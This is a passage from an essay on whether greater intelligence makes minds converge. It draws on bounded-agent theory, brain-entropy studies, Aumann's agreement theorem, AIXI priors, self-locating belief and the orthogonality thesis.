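*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition of convergence that seems to fit the repertoire reading much better. It describes how a single agent settles down, rather than how agents grow more similar to each other. The agents are *bounded*, meaning they have a finite number of internal states. A state here includes everything about the agent, such as its memory and the current settings of its learning method.

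"On the Convergence of Bounded Agents" considers the smallest number of states needed to reproduce exactly how an agent will behave from now on, whatever happens in its environment. The paper proves that this number never rises over time, and defines the agent's behaviour as having converged once the number can't fall any further.

For example, a gambler with two slot machines tries the left one once. If it pays, she plays it for the rest of her life, and otherwise she switches permanently to the right one. At the start, an imitation of her needs three states: one for the first try, one for playing left forever and one for playing right forever. After the first try, it needs only one state, because she always plays the same machine.

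The number of states fell from three to one as she learned, as the repertoire reading seems to predict. But suppose the left machine pays nine times out of ten and the right one pays once in ten. One time in ten, she'll be unlucky on her first try and settle on the worse machine forever. The number of states falls to one in that case too, because the definition requires only that her behaviour settle down, not that it be good. As Abel and colleagues point out, an agent that converges has in many cases stopped learning.

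In some environments a better player needs more states. Suppose seven machines each pay out on a different day of the week, and a player gets one try a day. A player who has worked out the pattern wins every day, and an imitation of her needs at least seven states. A player who always uses Monday's machine wins one day in seven, and an imitation of him needs only one state.

The number of states also depends on the environment. The same agent may need one state with the two slot machines and thousands in a hospital. We therefore can't tell much about an agent's intelligence from how far we can simplify its behaviour in one environment.

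Finally, the definition concerns the smallest possible imitation. The gambler who always plays the left machine may remember her childhood, worry about money or compose a song while she plays. These thoughts belong to her repertoire, but they don't add to the number because they don't affect which machine she plays.

Abel and colleagues also define convergence in performance. An agent's performance has converged when the difference in its future performance between visits to the same internal state can't shrink any further. They prove that performance and behaviour sometimes converge at different times. But a gambler who has settled on the worse machine has converged in both behaviour and performance.

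### Brain signals and test scores

In principle, human brains offer a more direct test. If the repertoire reading applies to people, those with higher test scores might have less varied brain activity. Nobody can count all the states of a brain, so researchers measure how unpredictable its signals are.

Saxe, Calderone and Morales (2018), in *Brain entropy and human intelligence*, expected the opposite result. They reasoned, much as Ashby had, that a brain needs many states to predict a highly variable world. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 892 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 who had lain in the scanner with no task. fMRI records changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, which roughly indicate where it is active. The participants had also taken a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning about visual patterns.

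Saxe and colleagues calculated the *sample entropy* of the signal from each small region. This measures how often similar stretches of the signal are followed by different values. A signal that runs 5, 3, 5, 3, 5 has a sample entropy near zero, while a random signal has a high one.

People with higher entropy in certain brain regions tended to have higher scores. The clearest link with vocabulary was in the left temporal lobe, near regions involved in reading and finding words. The standardised coefficients in the main regions ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, and entropy there accounted for 0.5% to 1.5% of the differences in estimated IQ. For vocabulary, people whose entropy was one standard deviation higher had, on average, an estimated IQ about one point higher.

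Even these figures may be too large. Saxe and colleagues chose the regions because entropy and scores were related there, and then measured the relation in the same people. This tends to exaggerate the effect, because a region is more likely to be chosen if chance makes the relation look stronger there. When they split the sample into two random halves, the link between the cerebellum and pattern reasoning almost vanished in one half.

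Other researchers have found the opposite relation. Xin, Yu and Gao (2024), in *The brain entropy dynamics in resting state*, report that earlier studies linked lower entropy to better working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The links appeared in two brain networks, one most active when the mind wanders and one that helps control demanding tasks. *The link to steady-state oxidative metabolism and hemodynamics varies across rs-fMRI metrics*, a study of how much oxygen the brain uses, also cites evidence that higher entropy goes with lower cognitive ability in healthy young adults.

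The disagreement is less surprising given the two parts of variety in Ashby's formula. A brain signal may be unpredictable because the person is having many different thoughts or because the signal is noisy, and sample entropy alone doesn't distinguish between them. If greater ability went with more useful variety and less noise, total variety could go up or down.

One way to separate random fluctuations from longer-lasting patterns is to average neighbouring points of the signal and recalculate its entropy at longer and longer time scales. The fluctuations tend to cancel out, while the patterns remain. Omidvarnia, Zalesky and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal complexity of fMRI is reproducible and correlates with higher order cognition*, applied this method to scans of 987 adults aged 22 to 35 and found that complexity across time scales correlated with fluid intelligence.

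*Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* used electrical recordings from 131 people taking an intelligence test. Higher scorers had more complex long-range processes. Their short-range processes seemed less complex, but this trend was too weak to rule out chance. If both results are correct, whether more intelligent brains are more or less varied depends on the scale of the processes measured.

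Xin and colleagues came closest to studying a repertoire. They took brain scans of 812 adults aged 22 to 35 and calculated entropy in a 72-second window that moved along each scan. They sorted the results into four recurring patterns of entropy across the brain. People who spent more time in the pattern with very low entropy did worse on tests of mental flexibility, self-control and speed. Those who spent more time in one of the two intermediate patterns did better on flexibility and speed, and people who switched patterns more often were also faster. The researchers also tested fluid intelligence but report no significant correlation with it.

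These results fit the repertoire reading poorly, since the least varied brain activity went with lower scores, but they don't refute it. Xin and colleagues sorted everyone's scans into the same four patterns, so their method could show how people divided their time among those patterns but not whether someone had a fifth. They and Omidvarnia and colleagues also both used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, so the two studies aren't independent confirmations.

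### Are high scorers more alike?

Some research on human intelligence is about the population reading, because it compares people with each other. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, but in the 1920s the psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that this tendency is weaker among more able people. He compared this to the law of diminishing returns in economics.

If Spearman was right, high scorers have less even abilities than low scorers. One might be brilliant with words and ordinary with shapes, and another the reverse. This would count against convergence in abilities. But a badly designed test can produce the same pattern. If a test has too few hard questions, many able people get nearly full marks, and the remaining differences between them come mostly from careless slips. A slip on one test doesn't predict a slip on the next, so able people's scores will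 seem weakly related even if their abilities are strongly related.

Researchers can also use brain scans to compare people. They show many people the same film, record how each brain responds from moment to moment, and check how well each pair of recordings matches. Emily Finn and colleagues (2020) described one pattern researchers might find, in which high scorers respond like one another while each low scorer responds in their own way. They named it after the first line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy families being alike.

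A match between high scorers would be evidence that their responses to that film converge, but not that any of them had a smaller repertoire of states. Suppose two viewers follow a complicated plot closely and a third stops following it after ten minutes. The first two suspect the butler, then the nephew, then the butler again, and their brains may match because the film leads them through the same series of states. The third is bored throughout, so he is less like the others, even though he has probably been in fewer states than either of them.

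### Beyond the human range

Correlations among people could show the direction of a trend within the range of people studied, but that range is small. The participants in Saxe and colleagues' study had an average estimated IQ of about 111, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the researchers say they don't know whether the relation holds at other levels, especially the extremes.

A trend within one kind of creature can also mislead us about another. Among human adults, each extra centimetre of height goes with roughly one more kilogram of weight. Extending that trend to a height of 5 metres gives a weight of about 400 kilograms, but a giraffe that tall weighs about a tonne. The people in these studies all have brains of the same basic design and nearly the same size, but a mind far more intelligent than any human would probably differ from us in ways that humans don't differ from each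 other.

Scanning 892 people once each allows comparisons between them, but it can't show whether any of them gained or lost states as they learned, which is what the repertoire reading is about. To find that out, researchers would have to scan the same people repeatedly as their abilities changed, and even then they would be measuring the variety of a signal rather than the number of mental states.

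Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of intelligence, though they are rougher still. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. The worm can crawl towards food, avoid some harmful chemicals and learn a few simple associations. A person can also be homesick, halfway through a proof or unsure whether she left the oven on. Over this range, greater intelligence has been accompanied by a far larger repertoire of states. A defender of the repertoire reading needs to explain why that trend would reverse somewhere above the human level.

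## Would ideal reasoners hold the same beliefs?

Very intelligent minds might still agree even if intelligence doesn't shrink a mind's repertoire. The owner of the faulty clock needs twelve states to keep it right, but on any one morning only one belief about its error is correct. Perhaps the evidence likewise settles what a good enough reasoner should believe on every question.

The best arguments for this view are about ideal reasoners whose beliefs are probabilities. Such a reasoner starts with a *prior*. When she learns something, she drops every possibility that it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The result is her *posterior*. For example, someone who thinks a die is fair gives each face a probability of 1/6. If she learns that it landed on an even number, she gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each.

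### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

A fact is *common knowledge* between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. If two people watch a vase fall and see each other watching, it is common knowledge between them that it fell.

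The proof relies on a fact about averages. If every class in a school is 40% girls, the whole school is 40% girls. If each of the same pupils also belongs to exactly one sports team, the teams can't all be 50% girls, because that would make the school 50% girls.

In Aumann's proof, the pupils correspond to the states of the world that the two people's common knowledge leaves open, and the girls to the states in which the event happens. Each class is a set of states that the first person's information might leave open, and each team is a set that the second person's might. If both posteriors are common knowledge, the first person's must be the same for every class and the second person's the same for every team. Both posteriors therefore equal the proportion of girls in the whole school. The common prior matters because it makes the two people agree on how much weight each pupil gets.

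Aumann also shows that two people who know each other's posteriors can still disagree. In his example there are four equally likely states. One person can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the other can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or is 4. The event is {1,4}, and the true state is 1. The first person gives the event a probability of 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability. But the second person can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 the first person wouldn't know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1. Their posteriors can differ because they aren't common knowledge.

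### Agreement through conversation

People can reach common knowledge by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their probabilities eventually agree, as long as the number of possible states is finite, a result they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

One example has nine equally likely states. Bob knows only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and Carly knows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Both want to know whether the true state is in {3,4}. The true state is 1.

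1. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces 1/3. He would have said the same if he had seen {4,5,6}, but he would have said 0 if he had seen {7,8,9}. It is now common knowledge that the state is not 7, 8 or 9.
2. Carly knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so she announces 1/2. If she had seen {5,6,7,8}, she would have said 0. It is now common knowledge that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4.
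3. Bob announces 1/3 again. If he had seen {4,5,6}, he would now know that the state was 4, and would have said 1.
4. Carly concludes that Bob saw {1,2,3}, and she moves to 1/3.

Carly has worked out what Bob must have seen, so she adopts his figure instead of splitting the difference. Liang (2022) uses the same example in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* and adds that such a conversation always takes fewer steps than the total number of sets the two people can tell apart, which is six here.

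Conversations between ideal reasoners can be very unlike human ones. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, while Alice gives them 90%. If Alice tells Bob her figure, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%. He will then have his own information as well as whatever her figure reveals, so if she expected his new estimate to be lower than hers, she would have a reason to lower her own.

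Aaronson also shows that ideal reasoners don't need very long conversations. For two people to come within a margin ε of each other, except with a small probability δ, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is on the order of a thousand. The bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know, so reasoners who know a great deal could agree on a question without exchanging all of it.

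Ideal reasoners who agree on one probability may still differ in their other beliefs. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to Ann and the other to Ben. Both give a probability of 1/2 to the coins matching, and they can repeat this figure forever without learning anything about each other's coin. But if both coins came up heads and they told each other so, they would be certain of a match. Liang uses an example with this structure to show that the probability people agree on can differ from the one they would reach by pooling their information. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021), a paper on such dialogues, also notes that consensus does not require everyone to have the same information.

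Common knowledge is also hard to reach. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a forum post that explains the proof, points out that the most obvious way to reach it is for both people to report everything they have observed, and that their agreement would then be unsurprising even without the theorem.

### When opinions merge

People with different priors can come to agree if they share enough evidence. Suppose two people watch repeated tosses of the same coin, which may be biased. The first thinks every degree of bias is equally likely. The second expects mostly heads, as the first would after seeing eight heads in a row. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are as follows.

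| Tosses so far | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 6 heads in 10 | 58% | 75% |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 60.0% | 60.3% |

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that shared evidence can bring two people's forecasts together. Suppose two people receive the same endless series of observations and agree at the start on which events have zero probability. Then both can be certain in advance that their forecasts of the whole future will become as close as anyone likes.

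The condition on the priors is essential. A third person who is certain that the coin is fair will still say 50% after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, or 600,000 in a million. The condition is also stricter than it looks. The first person in the table spreads her belief over infinitely many degrees of bias, so she gives zero probability to the coin being exactly fair. If it is fair, her forecasts for the next toss will approach the third person's 50%. But they will never agree on whether the proportion of heads would settle at exactly half in an endless series of tosses, because he gives this a probability of 1 and she gives it 0.

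On the other hand, two people can agree even though their priors have almost nothing in common. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example similar to a theft with four suspects. One detective is certain at first that the thief is Alan or Beth, and the other is certain that it is Carl or Dora. But if they learn that it was Alan or Beth, both will give each of those two a probability of 1/2. To agree, they only need to respond to this evidence in the same way.

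Merging has another limit, because it concerns forecasts of what people will observe. For any two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and evidence e, Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid e)}{P(h_2\mid e)} = \frac{P(e\mid h_1)}{P(e\mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

If both hypotheses predict the same observations, the first fraction on the right is always 1, and evidence never changes their relative probability. Suppose one theory of consciousness implies that lobsters feel pain and another implies that they don't, but both predict exactly the same behaviour and nerve activity. Two reasoners could share every observation of lobsters ever made and still disagree about whether lobsters feel pain as much as they did at the start.

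### One rational response or several

Ideal reasoners would converge on questions like this only if they started with the same prior. The economist John Harsanyi thought rational people would. According to Aumann, he held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

Philosophers call a closely related view the *uniqueness thesis*. Roger White's 2005 version, which Lederman quotes in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, is that a person's total evidence allows only one rational attitude to any proposition. *Permissivists* think that some evidence allows more than one.

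In his best-known argument for uniqueness, White supposes that the evidence in a trial makes it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty, but equally rational to believe that he is innocent. A juror could save time by taking a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so it seems she would have no reason to study the evidence instead. But taking the pill is plainly a bad way to find out whether someone is guilty. White concludes that the evidence can't support both beliefs.

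Miriam Schoenfield, a permissivist, has a good reply. She thinks people assess evidence by their own epistemic standards, such as how much weight they give to simplicity or to eyewitnesses. A juror who trusts her standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than not. The pill might give her a belief that is probably false by those standards, so she has a reason to refuse the pill, even if someone with other standards could rationally hold that belief.

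A defender of uniqueness can then ask why the juror trusts her own standards more than someone else's. Aaronson raises a similar problem for priors. People who trace their different opinions back through their friends, careers and teachers may end up at differences in their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion more because of the genes they happened to inherit. But a juror who tried to assess all her standards at once would have none left to assess them with, and the same is true of any reasoner, however intelligent.

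Thomas Kelly defends permissivism by appealing to an idea of William James. Believers have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and these can conflict. Two jurors might both think the evidence makes guilt 80% likely. One values finding the truth more and believes the defendant is guilty, while the other is more afraid of error and suspends judgement. Neither has clearly misread the evidence. But the argument works much better for all-or-nothing beliefs than for probabilities, because both jurors give guilt the same 80%.

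The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory is more troubling for the idea of a single rational prior. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and nobody knows anything else about their sizes. If all lengths are equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that the next cube's sides are at most 1 centimetre. But a cube with 1-centimetre sides has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and the largest possible volume is 8 cubic centimetres, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8. Ideal reasoners who all follow the rule "treat all possibilities equally" can therefore get different answers, depending on how they describe the possibilities.

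The example doesn't refute uniqueness, since there might be a correct prior that nobody has found. But someone who predicts convergence needs a reason to think that intelligence leads every mind to find that prior.

### What human disagreement shows

Human experts often disagree, even when they know and respect each other's views. Aumann considered whether, given his theorem, such disagreement shows that rational people can have different priors. He thought the argument was inconclusive because people may suspect each other of systematic biases in handling evidence.

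Lederman gives a different reply on behalf of uniqueness. He points out that Aumann's proof requires more than a common prior, for example common knowledge of which prior the two people share and that both update on it correctly. He constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, but still disagree because one of these further conditions fails. Two scientists with the same prior might therefore disagree openly for years without either being irrational.

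In their later paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two ideal reasoners with a common prior. In one of their examples, two people take turns announcing a probability of 1/4, four times in all, and then both settle on 3/4. The only exceptions are sequences in which one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So two people with a common prior can disagree for a long time, and people who have agreed for a long time may still have more to learn from each other.

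### The choice of reference machine

AIXI's prior looks like a good candidate for the one rational prior, except that it depends on the choice of language. It favours environments with shorter descriptions, and the length of a description varies between languages. A program that prints the digits of π takes many lines in most programming languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in command for it.

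The *reference machine* is the idealised computer whose programs the prior uses to measure length. For any two such machines, there is a fixed number of bits, c, such that the shortest description of anything on one is at most c bits longer than on the other. This is the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. The weights that the two priors give to any environment can therefore differ by a factor of up to

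$$2^{c}$$

If c is 100, this is about 10³⁰. Evidence can overcome even a disagreement this large. An observation twice as likely on one hypothesis as on another makes up for one bit, so a hundred such independent observations would be enough. Because both priors give every computable environment nonzero weight, two reasoners who only watch a computable world, and see the same things, will eventually make nearly the same predictions.

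An agent that acts may never get that evidence, because what it observes depends on what it does. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly by giving it the dogmatic prior described earlier.

Two AIXI agents with different reference machines could face the same two doors every day. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5, and the right one always gives 1. The first agent tries both doors and settles on the right one. The second starts out 99.9% certain that opening the right door even once would end all future rewards, so it opens the left one every day. The reward it gets there agrees with its prior, and it never learns what is behind the right door. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent is already making the best choice according to its prior.

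Leike and Hutter proved that the same kind of trick works for any computable policy that earns more than a negligible reward. They also showed that an AIXI agent built with one reference machine can score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure when the measure uses another. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to a choice of machine, and two ideal agents could each score poorly when measured with the other's machine.

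Allowing only simple, unbiased reference machines would exclude those built to produce a dogmatic prior. This is reasonable in practice, and few people would choose a dogmatic machine by accident. But a machine that is simple in one language can be complicated in another, so applying this rule requires first choosing a standard of simplicity. Even if everyone agreed to exclude the strangest machines, many reasonable ones would remain, and agents using them could still explore different things and end up with different evidence.

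### Limits that a shared prior leaves in place

Even if all very intelligent minds did start with the same prior, they could still disagree because they have different evidence. They could reduce the difference by sharing what they know, but no message can travel faster than light, which takes more than four years to reach Earth from the nearest other star. A mind near that star and a mind on Earth would always lack each other's last four years of experience, so each would be uncertain about events the other had already seen.

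Reasoners can also differ because their computing power is limited. Whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even depends on logic alone, not on evidence about the world. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the answer. A finite mind that can't do the calculation might reasonably say 50%, while a more powerful one is certain. As minds gain computing power they will come to agree on this question, but there will always be harder ones.

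Finite minds may also have to estimate probabilities from random samples of the possibilities. If two minds each use 100 samples to estimate a probability that is really 50%, their estimates will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, in opposite directions about half the time. With 10,000 samples, the typical error falls to half a percentage point. Aaronson uses such sampling to show that agents with limited computing power could imitate an ideal conversation so well that an observer couldn't tell the difference. But his upper bound on the computation required grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). When the margins δ and ε are both 0.1, that fraction is a billion, and a number exponential in a billion has hundreds of millions of digits. Aaronson says the method isn't practical, although he expects that someone could improve it.

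Limited memory can lead minds to different beliefs even when they have observed the same things. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that a finite mind has to compress its observations, and that what it keeps depends on what it is trying to estimate. For example, two people might watch the same weather for ten years, with one remembering only the total rainfall each year and the other only the longest dry spell. The first could better estimate the level of a reservoir, and the second the risk to crops. Takahashi's argument is theoretical, so it explains how such differences could arise but not how large they would be among very intelligent minds. A mind with more memory could keep both records, but no mind can record everything, because it is only a small part of the world it observes.

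### Lewis's two gods

We could remove all these limits and imagine minds that know every fact about their world. The philosopher David Lewis did this in 1979, in a thought experiment about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, including these, but neither knows which god he is.

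They lack a *self-locating belief*, a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. They already know every fact about the mountains and the gods, so no further fact of that kind would help them, and their beliefs about the world can match completely.

Now suppose both gods learn who they are. One comes to believe "I am on the tallest mountain", and the other "I am on the coldest mountain". If they swapped these beliefs, both would be wrong. The gods were more alike when they knew less, and they must differ to have complete self-knowledge. This is a direct problem for the limit premise, which implies that only one state remains when the demands on a mind reach their maximum. If one demand is to know where one is, two minds in different places can't both meet it in the same state.

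Such beliefs are important for action, even for an ideal mind, as an example from the philosopher John Perry shows. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to fix the bag. He had known all along that someone was spilling sugar and ought to stop, but he acted only once he believed that he was that person. An agent that couldn't form beliefs of this kind would often fail to achieve its goals, so it would be less intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition.

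Some philosophers don't accept that self-locating beliefs are a separate kind of belief. Robert Stalnaker, for example, argues that someone who doesn't know where he is doesn't know which of several possible worlds is actual. On that view, gods who knew everything about their world would already know who they were. This changes how we describe their ignorance but doesn't make convergence any easier, because the two gods' beliefs would differ from the start.

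Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out the difference either. The forum post on his proof sets self-location aside by assuming that every observer has a unique serial number. Two ideal reasoners could then agree that observer 7 has a 90% chance of being ill. But if one of them is observer 7, she will also believe that she is probably ill, and the other won't believe that about himself.

The difference may be small compared with everything the two minds have in common. Two copies of a town map can be identical except for the "You are here" mark. But a traveller at the station and another at the harbour will need to set off in different directions to reach the same hotel.

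## Would more intelligent minds share the same values?

Two minds that agreed about every fact could still use their knowledge for different purposes, such as curing diseases or counting grains of sand. For the limit premise to be true, intelligence would have to determine minds' final goals, the things they want for their own sake, as well as their beliefs.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of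 sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of π forever.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to look up each time. But he allows that a brilliant agent could have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic law of logic.

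The philosopher David Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis. Hume thought we can use reason to learn how the world is and how to get what we want, but reason alone can't make us want anything. Someone who believes the last train leaves at ten will hurry only if she wants to catch it. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

### Changing a planner's goal

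Armstrong offers a more concrete argument, based on how a planner can work. The planner predicts the possible outcomes of each action, rates them, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is the rating, or *utility*, of that outcome. P represents what the planner knows, and U represents its goal.

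Suppose a planner can use some land in two ways. An orchard has an 80% chance of producing 10 tonnes of apples and a 20% chance of producing nothing. A quarry with a few apple trees around it is certain to produce 5 tonnes of apples and 20 tonnes of stone. If the planner measures utility in tonnes of apples, the orchard has an expected utility of 8 and the quarry 5, so it chooses the orchard. If it measures utility in tonnes of stone, the figures are 0 and 20, so it chooses the quarry. Changing the goal changes the planner's choice but not its predictions or how well it makes them. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for agents built like this, because a programmer could replace their goal with any other.

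Many minds, such as humans and neural networks, have no separate part that holds their goals, so Armstrong gives further arguments to cover them. In one, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any decision. Someone who wanted to fill the world with paperclips could ask the oracle about each of her plans and carry out the best one. Together, they would pursue paperclips with superhuman intelligence. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why such an oracle couldn't exist, or why it couldn't help her.

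Fraudsters can be excellent judges of what other people feel without caring about them, and a forecaster doesn't have to care about a storm to predict its path. These examples count against the objection that an oracle with no values would make poor predictions because nobody can really understand people without caring about them.

Armstrong also points out that someone with a gun to her head will put all her intelligence into whatever the gunman demands. She would be just as clever whether he told her to solve equations, walk dogs or assemble cars. A designer could build both roles into one system, with a simple part that makes the threats and an intelligent part whose goal is to survive. The whole system would then work towards the simple part's goal.

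Legg and Hutter's formula is compatible with these arguments, even though it scores agents by the reward they collect and the environment determines what earns a reward. Different environments reward completely different achievements, so a high score shows that an agent can achieve many things when it has a reason to, not that it values them for their own sake. An agent that cared only about sand might ignore most rewards and score badly, but it could score as well as any other if it expected to receive sand in return for its rewards.

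### Possible minds and actual minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Great intelligence might be compatible with almost any goal even if nearly all the intelligent minds that ever exist have similar goals. An online essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that some people defend the claim about possibility and then act as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are hardly related.

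The limit premise is that maximal intelligence leaves just one state a mind can be in. This is false if two maximally intelligent minds could have different final goals, even if no such minds ever exist. The population reading could still be true of values, because it is about the minds that actually exist.

Actual minds might share values for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. Bostrom mentions that designers could give an artificial agent a particular goal, or that a digital copy of a human brain could inherit human motives. If a few companies built most of the world's artificial minds and gave them similar goals, they would have similar values however intelligent they were. Competition might also favour some goals over others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that it would favour goals that lead agents to increase their own intelligence.

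Armstrong opens his case by pointing out that famous scientists have held very different values. Darwin was humanitarian and Newton was vindictive, while Oppenheimer was on the political left and von Neumann on the right. These examples show that highly intelligent people don't necessarily share a morality, at least at the human level of intelligence. But a few examples can't show whether people's values tend to become somewhat more alike as intelligence increases, and all of these examples are human.

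### The argument from moral truth

Some people expect intelligent minds to converge on morality in particular. Their argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them.
3. A mind that discovers a moral truth will act on it.

Immanuel Kant's ethics is the best-known source for the view that all rational beings would share the same moral values. Kant thought that morality follows from reason itself. One of his tests is whether you could want everyone to follow the rule you are acting on. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. If the test does follow from reason, any rational being should accept it, whether human, alien or machine.

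Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths, but even if there are, those truths may not give everyone the same aims. If parents ought to put their own children first, two parents who accept this will each want their own child to get the last place in a lifeboat. Most moral theories also allow many ways to live, so one perfectly moral person could devote their life to botany and another to the violin.

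The second premise is hard to defend under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Bostrom notes that in standard decision theory, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. An agent that only wants to count sand might study human morality to predict what people will do, but it would have no obvious reason to ask whether that morality was correct.

Even an agent that did ask might find no answer. If a moral truth makes no difference to anything the agent can observe, the agent can't use evidence to choose it over its rivals, just as we couldn't use evidence to choose between the two theories of consciousness that disagreed about lobsters. Defenders of the premise can reply that mathematicians also discover truths without making observations. But an agent that gets its arithmetic wrong will miscount the sand, which gives it a reason to correct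 its mistake, while an agent that gets its ethics wrong may still count correctly and have no such reason.

Hume and Kant disagree most directly about the third premise. On Hume's view, a mind could know that cruelty is wrong and not care, whereas on Kant's, a fully rational agent who recognises a duty will act on it. If Kant is right and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then extremely intelligent minds should also be extremely moral.

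However, a mind might be very good at finding means to its ends without being rational in Kant's sense. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man may still be excellent at planning, and might schedule his painful operations for Tuesdays.

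Bostrom argues that orthogonality could hold even if, contrary to Hume, some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) similarly argues that Kant's kind of convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might be superintelligent in practice without these.

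The reply about overriding desires won't persuade anyone who thinks moral knowledge always outweighs desire. But people often do things they believe are wrong. A defender of the third premise can say that such people don't fully understand what they are doing, or that they are being irrational. Either answer makes the premise easier to defend, but only by requiring more of an intelligent mind than the ability to achieve goals.

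The argument also needs all three premises to be true. If the first is 70% likely, the second is 70% likely given the first, and the third is 70% likely given both, then the chance that all three are true is only about 34%.

### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a different kind of convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, having a reason to do something means that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, much as a scientist looks for a theory that fits many observations together.

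Smith claims that all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He counts a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so a person who likes wine and a person who likes beer could both agree that anyone who likes wine should go to a wine bar and anyone who likes beer should go to a pub.

Smith finds some encouragement in the history of moral argument, which helped many people who once disagreed deeply about slavery and women's rights to reach agreement. But those people already shared a great deal, including sympathy for others and a wish to justify themselves to their neighbours. A mind with neither might understand every step of the argument without being persuaded.

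David Sobel objected in 1999 that Smith had not given good reasons to expect fully rational agents to converge. Two people could know everything about wolves and deer and still disagree about whether to remove the wolves or protect them, because one cares most about reducing suffering and the other about preserving wild nature. Neither has a false belief to correct, and each one's desires may already fit together perfectly.

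Smith could say one of them must still be irrational, but he would then need a standard of rationality beyond knowledge and coherence, and a reason why every intelligent mind would meet it. He could also treat their different values as part of their circumstances, like a taste for wine. The two might then agree on what someone with each set of values should do, but one would still remove the wolves and the other would still protect them.

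Smith accepts that if fully rational agents would not converge on the same values, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes. His theory depends on this convergence, so anyone who uses it to predict convergence needs independent evidence that such agents would converge.

### Intelligence that can question its own goals

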